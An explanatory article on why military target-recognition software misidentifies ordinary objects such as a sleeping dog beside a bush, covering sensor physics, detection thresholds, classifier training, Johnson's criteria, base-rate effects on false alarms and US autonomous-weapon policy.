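# Why military robots with rich sensors misidentify ordinary objects

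## How a military robot turns sensor data into a named object

Automatic target recognition is the military name for software that finds and labels objects of interest in data from sensors on drones, ground robots or missiles. Engineers have worked on the problem since the 1960s. The software works best on a vehicle standing in the open. In woods or on a village street, it can mistake a harmless object for a threat or miss a real threat.

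Lora Weiss, a robotics researcher at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robots in the Fog of War* (2011) that some of the most advanced American drones carried dozens of sensors, including night-vision cameras, 3-D imagers and arrays of microphones. Most of them still could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush, even at noon. She argued that robots collected far more data than they could interpret in time to act, and cited The Economist's figure that American drones sent back 24 years' worth of video in 2009 alone. In one of her examples, the cameras of an unmanned jeep on a city street pick up a parked car, an open manhole and a group of schoolchildren crossing the road. Until software classifies each of these correctly, the jeep does not have the information it needs to avoid them.

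The remark about the dog is an experienced engineer's judgement, unsupported by a test or error rate. But Ratches (2011), of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a similar conclusion that same summer in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*. He wrote that recognition software performed usefully in simple scenes but raised an unacceptable number of false alarms in busier ones. He gave no current figures either, because they were classified.

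Both described the software of 2011, most of which compared shapes in the image with stored templates. According to the textbook *Automatic target recognition* (Schachter, 2020), nearly all such systems had by then come to classify targets with neural networks, which learn from examples. The dog and the bush are therefore a dated benchmark, and newer evidence is needed to tell whether newer software does better.

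Writers in 2011 also disagreed somewhat about how far the sensors were to blame. Weiss, in IEEE Spectrum, wanted both better sensing and better processing. *Robot Soldiers*, the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's comment on her article, repeated an Army officer's complaint, first reported by Wired, that a robot's machine gun reached 800 metres but its camera reached "a couple". Ratches thought that imaging sensors were already close to the limits of physics and that gains would have to come from algorithms. But the officer was probably talking about cameras on small ground robots, and Ratches mainly about the Army's thermal imagers.

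### The dog beside the bush

Suppose a robot is looking for people and vehicles, and the sleeping dog and its bush are in view. Both are clutter, meaning anything in a scene that returns a signal to the sensor but is not what the robot is looking for. Rocks, debris and parked cars can also be clutter, depending on the search. Ratches points out that the clutter that hides a vehicle differs from the clutter that hides a person. Suppose also that the robot is in an unstructured environment, one without the lanes, kerbs and signs that its software could otherwise rely on.

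The process starts with the robot's sensors. A daylight camera records reflected visible light. Many night-vision cameras amplify faint light. A thermal infrared camera images the heat radiation that objects emit, so it works in the dark. A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two side-by-side views. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3-D points. Radar, which uses radio echoes, has a longer range than lidar and is less affected by bad weather, but it gives a coarser picture. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes gathered along a flight path. A microphone array picks up sounds and estimates their direction.

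Errors can begin at this stage. From far away the dog may cover only a handful of pixels, and leaves may hide half of it. The robot's own parts can also block its sensors. Engineers at a Polish military research institute tested sensors on TAERO, an off-road vehicle that can run with or without a driver. They report in *Usability of Perception Sensors to Determine the Obstacles of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2023) that one of its lidars blocked the main camera's view of the road directly ahead.

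The sensor produces numbers, which software cleans up before it looks for objects. The software removes noise, steadies the image, corrects dead pixels and aligns the pictures from different sensors. This cleanup can make a dog harder to distinguish from a bush. TAERO's thermal camera spreads its shades of grey between the lowest and highest temperatures it measures, so a hot engine in the same frame could leave a dog and a sun-warmed bush almost the same grey. If the thermal and daylight pictures are misaligned, the dog's heat may appear to come from the bush.

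Next comes detection, the judgement that something is there. Schachter tested several hundred detection algorithms, some of them very simple. One slides a small window across a thermal image and computes

T = |m₁ − m₂|

where m₁ is the average brightness inside the window and m₂ the average brightness of the area around it. A large T marks a candidate. Schachter also tried the formula without the absolute value, so that it finds only objects warmer than their surroundings. That version did better on his test images, but he cautions that it would not have been a top performer had the images contained more cold vehicles on warm ground.

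Neither version contains any information about what a dog is. A warm dog on cool ground passes the test for the same reason a warm engine does. A detector based on movement would instead miss the sleeping dog and might pick out the bush if the wind was blowing.

Someone then has to choose how large T must be before the software reports a detection. Dudgeon and Lacoss, in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, describe the trade-off in classical detection theory between the probability of declaring a target that is present and the probability of declaring one that is absent. With a lower threshold, the robot finds more real targets but also mistakes more dogs for targets. Labelling a harmless object as a threat is a false alarm, while failing to detect a real threat or labelling it harmless is a miss. For a given detector and set of images, moving the threshold can reduce one type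 of error only by increasing the other.

Many systems therefore add a second filter after the first. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic arrangement for radar images to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A pre-screening stage removes regions that clearly contain no target, a discrimination stage tries to separate real targets from natural clutter, and a classification stage names what remains. Early papers often used "detection" to mean pre-screening alone, while later ones also include discrimination, so detection rates from different decades may not measure the same thing.

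If the detected dog passes the filters, the robot gives it a label, which can be more or less specific. Recognition means deciding what kind of object it is, such as a vehicle or an animal. A robot that reports the dog as a person lying down has detected it correctly but failed at recognition. Identification means deciding which type of vehicle it is, such as a T-72 tank rather than an M1. Usage varies. Ratches adds a level for telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, and another, "fingerprinting", for picking out one particular vehicle, such as the one that planted a bomb. He reports that performance is significantly worse at all these levels than at detection.

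Misjudged size is a common cause of misidentification. In an image, a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same number of pixels, and Schachter remarks that without accurate scale the software cannot distinguish a hummingbird from a helicopter. If the robot has no rangefinder, its software usually estimates distance with a shortcut, such as assuming the ground is flat. On a slope, that estimate can be badly off, which makes the object's estimated size wrong too.

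This is one reason Ratches considers objects easier to identify from the air. An aircraft's altitude is usually known, and objects on the ground are harder to mistake for vehicles when seen from above. If he is right, the sleeping dog is a worse problem for a ground robot than for the drones Weiss had in mind.

The software gives each possible label a confidence score. For a dog, it might give 0.55 to "person", 0.30 to "bush" and 0.15 to "animal" (invented numbers). The scores depend on which labels the software has and which examples it learned from. They are not measured error rates, and a wrong label can get a high score.

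Tracking software then links detections from one frame to the next, so that the robot treats the patch as one object over time. It can link the wrong detections. If a person walks past the bush, the software may attach the person's track to the dog, along with the label "person". Thirty frames of the same dog from the same angle will also tend to produce the same mistake, so a system that counts them as thirty independent confirmations will assign far too much confidence to the wrong label.

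The final step is a report, which according to Schachter gives at least the object's location, the categories assigned to it and their estimated probabilities. The radio link may have room for only part of this, in which case the operator or machine must decide using an incomplete report. For example, an operator who receives the word "person" without its probability of 0.55 can't tell that the software was unsure.

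### How a classifier learns its labels

A classifier is software that assigns one label from a list to a piece of sensor data. Developers build it from example images rather than written rules for what each object looks like. People mark what each patch of an image shows, such as a truck, a person or a dog. These marks are called the ground truth, and developers check the software's answers against them.

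A neural network turns the numbers in an image into a probability for each label on its list through a long series of multiplications and additions. The multipliers, called weights, start out more or less random, so the first answers are useless. Training compares each answer with the ground truth and computes an error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If it gave "dog" 0.15 for a picture of a dog, the error is −ln 0.15, or about 1.9. If it gave 0.60, the error would be about 0.5. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and in which direction to adjust it. After many rounds of adjustment, the errors on the training images become small.

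Developers then test the classifier on a separate set of labelled images, called the test set. A good score means the network has learned something that works on new images of a similar kind, but developers cannot tell from the score what it has learned or whether it will work in a different place or season.

The choice of training examples therefore matters. Ratches writes that a military training set should cover each vehicle by day and night, in every season, standing, moving and firing, wet from rain or under camouflage, and against all the relevant backgrounds. Nobody can collect all of that, so someone has to pick a sample, and government evaluators and industrial developers usually argue over whether it is good enough, according to Ratches. Realistic military imagery was mostly secret, so university researchers developed their algorithms on images of civilian vehicles on American highways.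 Ratches thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to extrapolate from those to the battlefield.

The Polish engineers encountered this problem on a small scale when they applied YOLOv5 to recordings from an off-road drive. YOLOv5 is a widely used recognition network whose training images showed city objects such as cars, bicycles, traffic signs and pedestrians. It recognised people in both the daylight and thermal images, but not a barrel that the team had placed among the vegetation. The engineers show example images but report no success rates, so it is unclear how often either result would occur. Still, the results are what one would expect from a network trained on many images of pedestrians and probably few or none of barrels in bushes.

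### Steering, alerting and selecting

A wrong label matters more or less depending on what the robot does with it. Three uses should be considered separately because a system may be good enough for one but not another.

The simplest task is steering round obstacles. The robot needs to know whether something is in its way and whether it can safely drive over or through it. If it mistakes a bush for something solid, it makes an unnecessary detour, but if it mistakes a dog for a bush it can push through, it can kill the dog. The processing must also be fast enough for the vehicle's speed. The Polish engineers working on TAERO took 100 laser points as the minimum for classifying a tree trunk, and concluded that the vehicle could drive itself off-road at up to about 2.8 metres per second, roughly 10 kilometres an hour. At higher speeds, it must recognise the trunk from farther away to brake in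 time, and at that distance too few laser pulses hit it.

In the alerting role, the software marks possible targets and a person decides what they are. Specialists call this aided target recognition, and Schachter writes that most systems sold as automatic are of this type. Such aids are attractive because they save time. Ratches cites measurements in which a person using one found targets about ten times faster than a person alone. The person can also catch the mistake about the dog, though checking takes time and attention. Ratches warns that operators switch the aid off if it raises too many false alarms. A crew that fires at a false target also gives away its own position.

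The remaining role is selecting the target, with nobody checking the label before the weapon acts. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on this, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from a human operator. The directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on the technology's sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a weapon with a crude heat detector could fall into the same category as one with an excellent neural network.

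Selecting a target may also require more than a correct label. Weiss's IEEE Spectrum article describes a hypothetical armed robot sentry that detects someone running out of a store. The person may have robbed the store or may be late for a bus. The label "person" is correct in both cases but does not indicate whether the person is a threat.

The line between alerting and selecting is less firm than the definitions suggest. Schachter predicts that if the software comes to recognise targets better than the people supervising it, they will defer to it and remain in the loop only for "ethical cover". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. The paper is less clear about full autonomy. It states that no one has fielded a drone that handles the whole sequence from navigation to strike by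 itself, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

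## What each kind of sensor records, and why different objects can look alike to it

A thermal camera with 640 × 480 pixels, running at 30 frames a second, produces more than nine million readings every second. If a dog 230 metres away fills a patch 8 pixels high and 12 wide, only about 100 of the 307,200 readings in each frame come from the dog, and the rest come from grass, sky and whatever else is in view. Averaging several frames reduces random noise, but it can't restore detail that the lens didn't resolve in any of them.

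Enlarging the patch doesn't help either. Many classifiers accept only images of a fixed size, often 224 pixels square, so software stretches small patches to fit. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) points out that a blurred image can always be resized to 224 pixels, but that the optics still limit how much information reaches the network.

Probability theory sets a more general limit. Suppose a sensor returns the reading x. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of "dog" against "bush" change by the factor

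L = P(x | dog) / P(x | bush)

which compares how often each object would produce that reading. If both would produce it equally often, L is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A thousand such readings multiply the odds by 1 a thousand times. Two real objects seldom match perfectly, but L can come very close to 1, and whether it does depends on which physical quantity the sensor records.

### Faint light

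An image intensifier, the tube inside many night-vision goggles, converts moonlight or starlight to electrons, multiplies them and fires them at a screen that glows where they hit. The picture shows how much light each surface reflects, in shades of a single colour, so a tan dog in dry grass may differ from the grass only in texture and outline.

Losing colour matters because colour is a good way to pick out plants. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes experiments in which two bands of light, one red and one near infrared, were more reliable for classifying terrain than an ordinary colour picture. Live leaves reflect far more near infrared than red, so they stand out when software compares the two. An intensifier adds both bands into one brightness, so software can no longer compare them.

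Faint light is also noisy in itself, because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel receives λ photons on average, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √λ. Suppose the dog reflects 10 per cent more light than the bush. At 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 1,000 photons and the noise is about 100. At 10 photons, the difference is one photon and the noise is about three. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) simulated this by dimming test images and drawing a random photon count for each pixel. At low counts, even people could not reliably name the object.

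An image intensifier amplifies photon noise along with the signal. In a 1999 comparison that the National Research Council cites, intensified images were too noisy for stereo software to match the left and right views, which it must do to measure distance. Newer intensifiers may do better, but photon noise would remain even in a perfect one.

### Heat

Thermal infrared cameras don't need moonlight. The power a surface emits as heat radiation per unit of area is

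W = εσT⁴

where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε is its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily the surface radiates. A camera that measures only W cannot distinguish a warmer surface from one that radiates better. Near 27 °C, a 2 per cent difference in emissivity changes W about as much as a temperature difference of 1.5 degrees does, ignoring reflected heat. Reflected heat causes confusion too. An unpainted metal sheet lying on the ground emits little and reflects a lot, so it may look as cold as the sky above it.

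Rocks and metal warm and cool at different rates from soil and leaves, so their temperatures tend to cross twice a day, often some time after dawn and again around dusk. The contrast between them then shrinks or vanishes, an effect called thermal crossover. A dog produces its own heat, but its coat insulates it, and on a warm day the ground may get as warm as the coat's surface.

The evidence on how much crossover matters is mixed. In the same 1999 comparison, thermal cameras with refrigerated detectors kept enough contrast for obstacle detection even at crossover. Uncooled cameras, which are cheaper, failed because they needed about 15 milliseconds to form an image, long enough for the robot's motion to blur it. If a robot turns at 30 degrees a second, its camera swings through nearly half a degree in that time. With 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, that blurs the dog by about five pixels.

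Air weakens the contrast further. In the calculation that *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) describes, the temperature difference shrinks with range R, in effect as

ΔT(R) = ΔT(0) · e^(−αR)

where α describes how strongly the atmosphere absorbs the radiation. With a difference of 4 degrees at the object and an α of 0.5 per kilometre (invented numbers), about 1.5 degrees would remain at 2 kilometres.

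In sunshine, a thermal camera often records too many warm objects. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) describes a simple method for finding people, standing in for poachers, in thermal video from a drone. The software kept the hottest 1 per cent of pixels, then looked for strong local contrast and a size of 20 to 50 centimetres. The temperature cut retained 95 per cent of the pixels that contained people. But it keeps the hottest 1 per cent even when nobody is there, so a sun-warmed rock of the right size could pass all three tests.

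At long range, an object's size and shape are little help in identifying it. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes small infrared targets as covering one pixel to tens of pixels, with little recognisable shape and a signal that noise and clutter often swamp. Faulty pixels in the camera can also create false targets. According to *Filter design for small target detection on infrared imagery using normalized-cross-correlation layer* (2020), even the best correction methods miss some faulty pixels, and most of those look very similar to small real targets.

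### Laser pulses

Lidar can measure an object that doesn't stand out from its background in light or heat. It records a cloud of points that shows the object's shape but little about its material. A barrel, a tree stump and a crouching person may produce similar clouds, especially if each cloud has only a few points.

A lidar may put only a few points on an object even at short distances. The Army's experimental robots of 2001 carried a lidar with a resolution of about 9 milliradians, or 18 centimetres at 20 metres. The National Research Council counted five points from top to bottom as enough to detect an obstacle reliably, so at that distance the obstacle would have to be 90 centimetres tall. A dog half a metre high would have to be within about 11 metres, or about 33 metres with a finer, 3-milliradian scanner of the same period.

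A scanner with more beams doesn't always give a clearer picture. *Usability of Perception Sensors to Determine the Obstacles of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* reports that on the Polish test vehicle TAERO, a 16-beam scanner outlined a person more clearly than a 32-beam one. The 32 beams were spread over a vertical angle of 90 degrees and the 16 beams over only 22.5, so the average gaps between beams were about 2.8 and 1.4 degrees. At 20 metres, those gaps are roughly 1 metre and 0.5 metres, so a dog could fit entirely between two beams of the 32-beam scanner. The scanners were also mounted in different places on the vehicle, so beam spacing may not explain the whole difference.

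Vegetation makes the lidar point cloud harder to interpret. A blade of grass may intercept part of a pulse while the rest hits whatever is behind it, so one pulse can return several echoes. A scanner that keeps only the first echo may record the grass and miss a dog behind it. The National Research Council summarises experiments in which lidar and radar could detect an obstacle of about 45 by 65 centimetres, roughly the size of a dog, a few metres into tall grass if the grass was not too dense. In brush, lidar could detect objects only out to about one metre.

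The strength of the laser echo also helps distinguish objects. DSIAC's *Perception and Navigation Algorithms for Legged Robots*, from a US defence information centre, describes software that divides the space around a robot into a grid at three heights and adds up the echo strength in each cell. Thin grass scatters the points and returns weak echoes, while a trunk returns strong ones, so the software can find a tree in the grass. However, echo strength also depends on distance, angle and how dark the surface is at the laser's wavelength, so a dark-coated dog might look less solid than it is. According to the article, the method may also miss barbed wire, and tall grass can hide a tree from the sensors.

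Shape alone is especially misleading when harmless things are shaped like obstacles, which is why robots that steer by geometry have swerved around clumps of grass. In an extreme case, members of the National Research Council's committee watched robots halt because their lidar had registered a dust cloud as a wall or a dense field of obstacles. The Polish engineers are largely right that lighting doesn't affect lidar, but the dust clouds and DSIAC's warning about raindrops and snow on the sensor suggest they are too optimistic in saying the same about weather.

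### Radar echoes

Radar penetrates dust and smoke much better than lidar, and it can detect wire fences. The strength of its echoes depends heavily on how well an object conducts electricity and how much water it contains. A wet bush may therefore give a stronger echo than a dry wooden crate that could damage the robot. The National Research Council warns that radar produces a high rate of false positives unless software combines its data with data from other sensors.

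Synthetic aperture radar gives a much finer picture than ordinary radar, but the picture differs from a photograph in ways that affect recognition. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, such as stones and stalks. These echoes are waves that reinforce or cancel one another depending on tiny differences in the distance they travel. This produces a grainy pattern called speckle, which makes even an evenly planted field look mottled.

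Speckle can produce bright spots where there is no object. In the standard model for a uniform field, the probability that a pixel is more than k times as bright as the average is e^(−k), so in an image of a million pixels, about 45 would be more than ten times as bright as the average. Averaging several independent images of the field reduces the effect, but it loses detail or takes more time.

Metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect radar straight back to the aircraft, so a truck tends to appear as a cluster of bright points with no clear outline. A tractor or a rubbish skip can produce a similar cluster. The pattern changes when the truck turns, because different corners then face the radar. Two images of the same truck from different angles can differ more than images of two kinds of truck from the same angle.

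Zhou and colleagues list changes of pose, moving parts, speckle and partial concealment among the conditions that recognition software for SAR must handle. They also list layover, a distortion that occurs because radar places echoes in the image by distance. The top of a tall pole is closer to the aircraft than its base, so it appears shifted towards the aircraft and may overlap a parked car in the image. The researchers caution that, because of such differences, methods designed for photographs do not always work on SAR without adaptation. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, the dog would cover only a few pixels, and any pattern it had would be hard to distinguish from speckle.

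### Sound

A microphone records changes in air pressure. An array of them finds direction from differences in arrival time. For two microphones a distance d apart, sound arriving at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches one of them later by

Δt = d sin θ / c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. If the microphones are 20 centimetres apart, the delay is never more than about 0.6 milliseconds, so small timing errors become noticeable errors in direction.

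Wind causes such errors because turbulence makes the pressure fluctuate differently at each microphone. Echoes cause them too. If a wall blocks the direct sound of an engine, the microphones receive mainly the reflection from a house across the street, and the software places the engine there. Sound also takes almost three seconds to travel a kilometre, so a vehicle that far away moving at 10 metres a second has gone nearly 30 metres by the time its sound arrives.

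The robot's own engine is often the worst source of noise. In open air, sound intensity falls with the square of distance. If the robot's engine is one metre from its microphones, the sound of an equally loud engine 100 metres away is 10,000 times weaker when it reaches them. Filters can remove some of the robot's noise because its engine speed is known, but a distant engine of a similar type makes much of its sound at the same frequencies. A tractor and a military truck may also be hard to tell apart if their diesel engines produce similar frequencies. Microphones give almost no information about the sleeping dog, which hardly makes a sound.

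### How many pixels a person needs

Distance limits every imaging sensor. John Johnson of the US Army's night-vision laboratory developed the best-known rule for estimating when an object becomes too small to name in 1958. Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001) describe his method in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*. Observers looked through image intensifiers at military targets and at bar patterns with the same contrast. Johnson found the finest bars they could make out at a given distance, then calculated how many pairs of these dark and light bars would fit across the target's critical dimension. This was usually its smallest dimension, such as the height of a vehicle or the width of a man.

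His results, known as Johnson's criteria, give the number of line pairs at which observers succeed half the time. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list them as 1.0 ± 0.25 for detection, 4.0 ± 0.8 for recognition and 6.4 ± 1.5 for identification. They also give a later formula for other success rates. If N is the number of line pairs across the target and N₅₀ the number for 50 per cent success, then

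P = x^E / (1 + x^E), with x = N/N₅₀ and E = 2.7 + 0.7x

Setting P to 0.9 gives an x of about 1.75, so 90 per cent success takes about 75 per cent more line pairs.

If a camera has 640 pixels across a 10-degree view, each pixel covers 0.0156 degrees, or 0.000273 radians. A line pair needs at least two pixels, one for the dark bar and one for the light, so the greatest range at which the camera can fit N line pairs into the height of a 0.5-metre-high dog is 0.5 / (2N × 0.000273) metres.

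| Task | Line pairs | Pixels across the dog's height | Range for 50% success | Range for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2 | about 920 m | about 520 m |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 8 | about 230 m | about 130 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 12.8 | about 140 m | about 80 m |

Between 230 and 920 metres, an observer can often tell that something is there but not that it is a dog. These ranges are rough, since the ± 0.8 on recognition alone moves the 230 metres to anywhere from 190 to 290. If the dog is asleep and only 25 centimetres high, all the ranges halve.

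They also depend on good contrast and an uncluttered scene. In a 1983 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues review, observers needed 0.5 line pairs for detection in low clutter but 2.5 in high clutter. The higher figure would cut the detection range for the dog to about 370 metres. Other features of the background can matter too. In a 1970 experiment, roughly 20 per cent more observers found vehicles against foliage than against sand.

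A formula from 2004, which the Army first developed for camouflaged targets in thermal images, shows what weak contrast does. In moderate clutter, the number of line pairs for detection is

N₅₀ = 6/ΔT² + 0.75

Here ΔT combines the average temperature difference between target and background with the unevenness of temperature within the target. The observer needs about 1.1 line pairs at a ΔT of 4 degrees and 6.75 at 1 degree. Applied loosely to the dog, these figures cut the detection range from about 815 metres to about 135. Because unevenness counts, a target with warm and cool parts keeps some contrast even when its average temperature matches the background. This may be one reason the cooled cameras still worked at thermal crossover.

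Johnson's figures don't show how common false alarms are. Ratches and colleagues explain that the field experiments behind the later success curves kept false alarms extremely low by design, because observers were told to respond only when very confident. A robot whose software must label everything it detects can't withhold a label when it is unsure.

The Army has since replaced Johnson's criteria. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call them "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest detail an observer can resolve. Two cameras with the same limit get the same score even if one shows coarser detail much more clearly. The replacement, the targeting task performance metric, adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum visible contrast at every level of detail. In their experiments, it predicted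 recognition and identification more accurately. Johnson's line pairs are still used for quick estimates.

### How many pixels software needs

All these measures describe human observers. Recent work on software gives pixel counts of about 5 to 30, depending on the task and scene.

*Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) cites earlier findings that 5 × 5 pixels are enough to detect people in thermal images, provided that people are the only expected targets and false positives are not a major concern. Neither condition holds for a robot on a village street. For automatic braking in cars, *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that a pedestrian must be about 20 pixels tall in the image for a neural network to detect them with high confidence.

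*HEROIC* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects named in ordinary words, provides the most direct measurement. It tested how well a second piece of software could separate real detections from false ones, using about 64,000 detections checked against the ground truth. The software did no better than chance on objects under 20 pixels and became reliable at 30 pixels. On the robots' wide-angle cameras, a standing person spans 30 pixels at 13.8 metres, while a person with only 30 per cent of the body visible in rubble spans 30 pixels at 4.2 metres.

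With the 10-degree camera, the dog would cover 30 pixels at about 60 metres, far closer than the 230 metres at which Johnson's observers would recognise it half the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because reliably rejecting false detections is a stricter test than naming an object correctly half the time, and other software may need fewer pixels.

*YOLOatr* (2025) reports much better results, with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in recognising vehicles in thermal images at distances up to 5,000 metres, a task it describes as prohibitive for human vision. But a distance means little without the number of pixels on the vehicle, which also depends on the lens. A 3,840-pixel camera with a 2.3-degree telephoto view would put about 287 pixels across a 1.5-metre object at 500 metres, by the calculation in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*. Such a lens could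 show the dog in great detail, but the robot would first have to locate the dog to point the lens at it.

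## Why rare threats and fixed label lists produce false alarms

Suppose the robot has a sharp image of the dog, and its software estimates a 0.3 probability that the dog is a threat. The robot still needs a rule for deciding whether to raise an alarm, usually a probability threshold that someone has to choose.

### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that an object is a threat, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p)A on average, and staying silent costs pM. An alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

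p > A / (A + M)

The dog sets off an alarm if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.25, but not if the two errors are equally bad, which puts it at 0.5. The same formula appears wherever software sorts cases and one kind of error is worse than the other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of software for allocating donor kidneys, weighted one error from 0.1 to 9 times as heavily as the other, which moves the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.1.

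Depending on the robot's task, a false alarm may cause a detour, take up an operator's time or kill a bystander, while a miss may kill a soldier. No sensor can measure how much worse one error is than the other. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) examines when a robot should act on its own prediction and when it should defer to a fallback. The best policy was to act on every prediction when the penalty for errors was low, but to defer often when it was 20 times the penalty for deferring. The method finds the best threshold for given penalties, but the user has to supply them.

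Sometimes nobody makes this choice deliberately. Many developers use scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library whose two-class classifiers switch from one label to the other at a probability of 0.5 by default. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is most likely not the best setting for the task. A developer who leaves it unchanged is in effect treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

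Radar engineers often set a tolerable rate of false alarms instead of specifying how serious each kind of error is. Zhou and colleagues describe the standard method, constant false alarm rate detection, which adapts the threshold to the local background. In its simplest form, it flags a pixel that is more than k times as bright as the average of its neighbours. In the model of a uniform field given earlier, a harmless pixel passes this test with probability e^(−k), so a k of 13.8 allows about one false alarm per million pixels. False alarms may be far more common in a real field, because hedges and wire fences make it less uniform than the model. Engineers who choose a tolerable rate are still judging how serious the errors are, but less explicitly.

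Developers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of threats found against the share of harmless objects flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither the curve nor the area depends on how common threats are, so a detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare.

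### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

If the robot passes 10,000 objects and 10 of them are threats, the base rate, or the share of objects that are threats, is 0.1 per cent. A detector that catches 95 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless objects will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 100 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real threats, is therefore about 9 per cent.

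In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of threats detected and f the share of harmless objects flagged,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The likelihood ratio L from the previous section gives the same answer. An alarm is 95 times as likely from a threat as from a harmless object, so it multiplies the odds of a threat by 95. The odds were 1 to 999 before the alarm, so they become 95 to 999, which is a probability of about 9 per cent.

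Catching more threats would barely improve precision, which would rise from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent if the detector found all ten. To reach 90 per cent precision while catching 95 per cent of threats, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 9,500 harmless objects. The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 95 per cent of threats.

| Harmless objects wrongly flagged | Precision if 1 object in 1,000 is a threat | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 2 is |
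|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 9,500 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

Raising the threshold would cut false alarms, but the detector would also miss more threats. Suppose the scores of harmless objects and of threats follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold catches 95 per cent of threats and flags 1 per cent of harmless objects, as in the example. If the threshold were raised until precision reached 90 per cent, the detector would catch only about 55 per cent of threats. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but some loss is unavoidable unless the detector improves.

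A robot could also require several pieces of evidence, such as a hot engine, wheels and the right size, before labeling an object a truck. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models this approach for surveillance systems that flag people by matching attributes. False alarms fall very quickly as the required number of matches rises, but once that number exceeds what a real target usually shows, detections fall exponentially too. A truck half hidden by trees shows few of its features, so a strict rule would tend to miss deliberately concealed trucks.

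The base-rate problem is well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) assumed a small network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. If a detector caught every attack record but also flagged about 1 harmless record in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. He argued that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm. In a US Army Research Laboratory paper, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still flagged around 1 harmless event in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000.

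Mine clearance shows how rare threats can be on the ground. According to RAND's *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003), deminers in Cambodia detected 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, of which only 90,000, or about 1 in 2,200, were anti-personnel mines or explosives. The figures come from a press release and are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude. Because they count objects that had already set off a metal detector, they measure the detector's precision, not the base rate of threats among all objects in the soil. But that precision would be the base rate for any second device that sorted the detected items. If the second device flagged 95 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of harmless items, as in the example, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be real.

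Mines can be much more common at test sites than in real fields. *MineInsight* (2025), a collection of sensor recordings for demining robots, has 37 inert mines and 30 common items laid out on three tracks, so more than half of the placed objects are mines. With the same detector, about 99 per cent of the alarms on those objects would be real. The collection is useful for comparing sensors, but precision measured on it would be a poor estimate of precision in a field in Cambodia.

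A detector can have a good AUC but poor precision on real sensor data. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) searched drone images for a small plastic mine. The camera recorded 272 colour bands. One of their methods, a matched filter, scored each pixel by its resemblance to the mine's known spectrum. On the full scene of about 5.9 million pixels, it had an AUC of 0.994 but an average precision, taken over all thresholds, of 0.043. Cropping the scene to about 530,000 pixels around the mines left the AUC at 0.994 and raised average precision to 0.523.

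Cropping made the 248 mine pixels about eleven times as common, but it also removed objects that confused the filter. The worst false alarms came from markers that surveyors lay on the ground to align aerial images. The markers' spectra did not resemble the mine's, and the researchers could not yet explain the error. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the higher base rate and how much from removing the markers.

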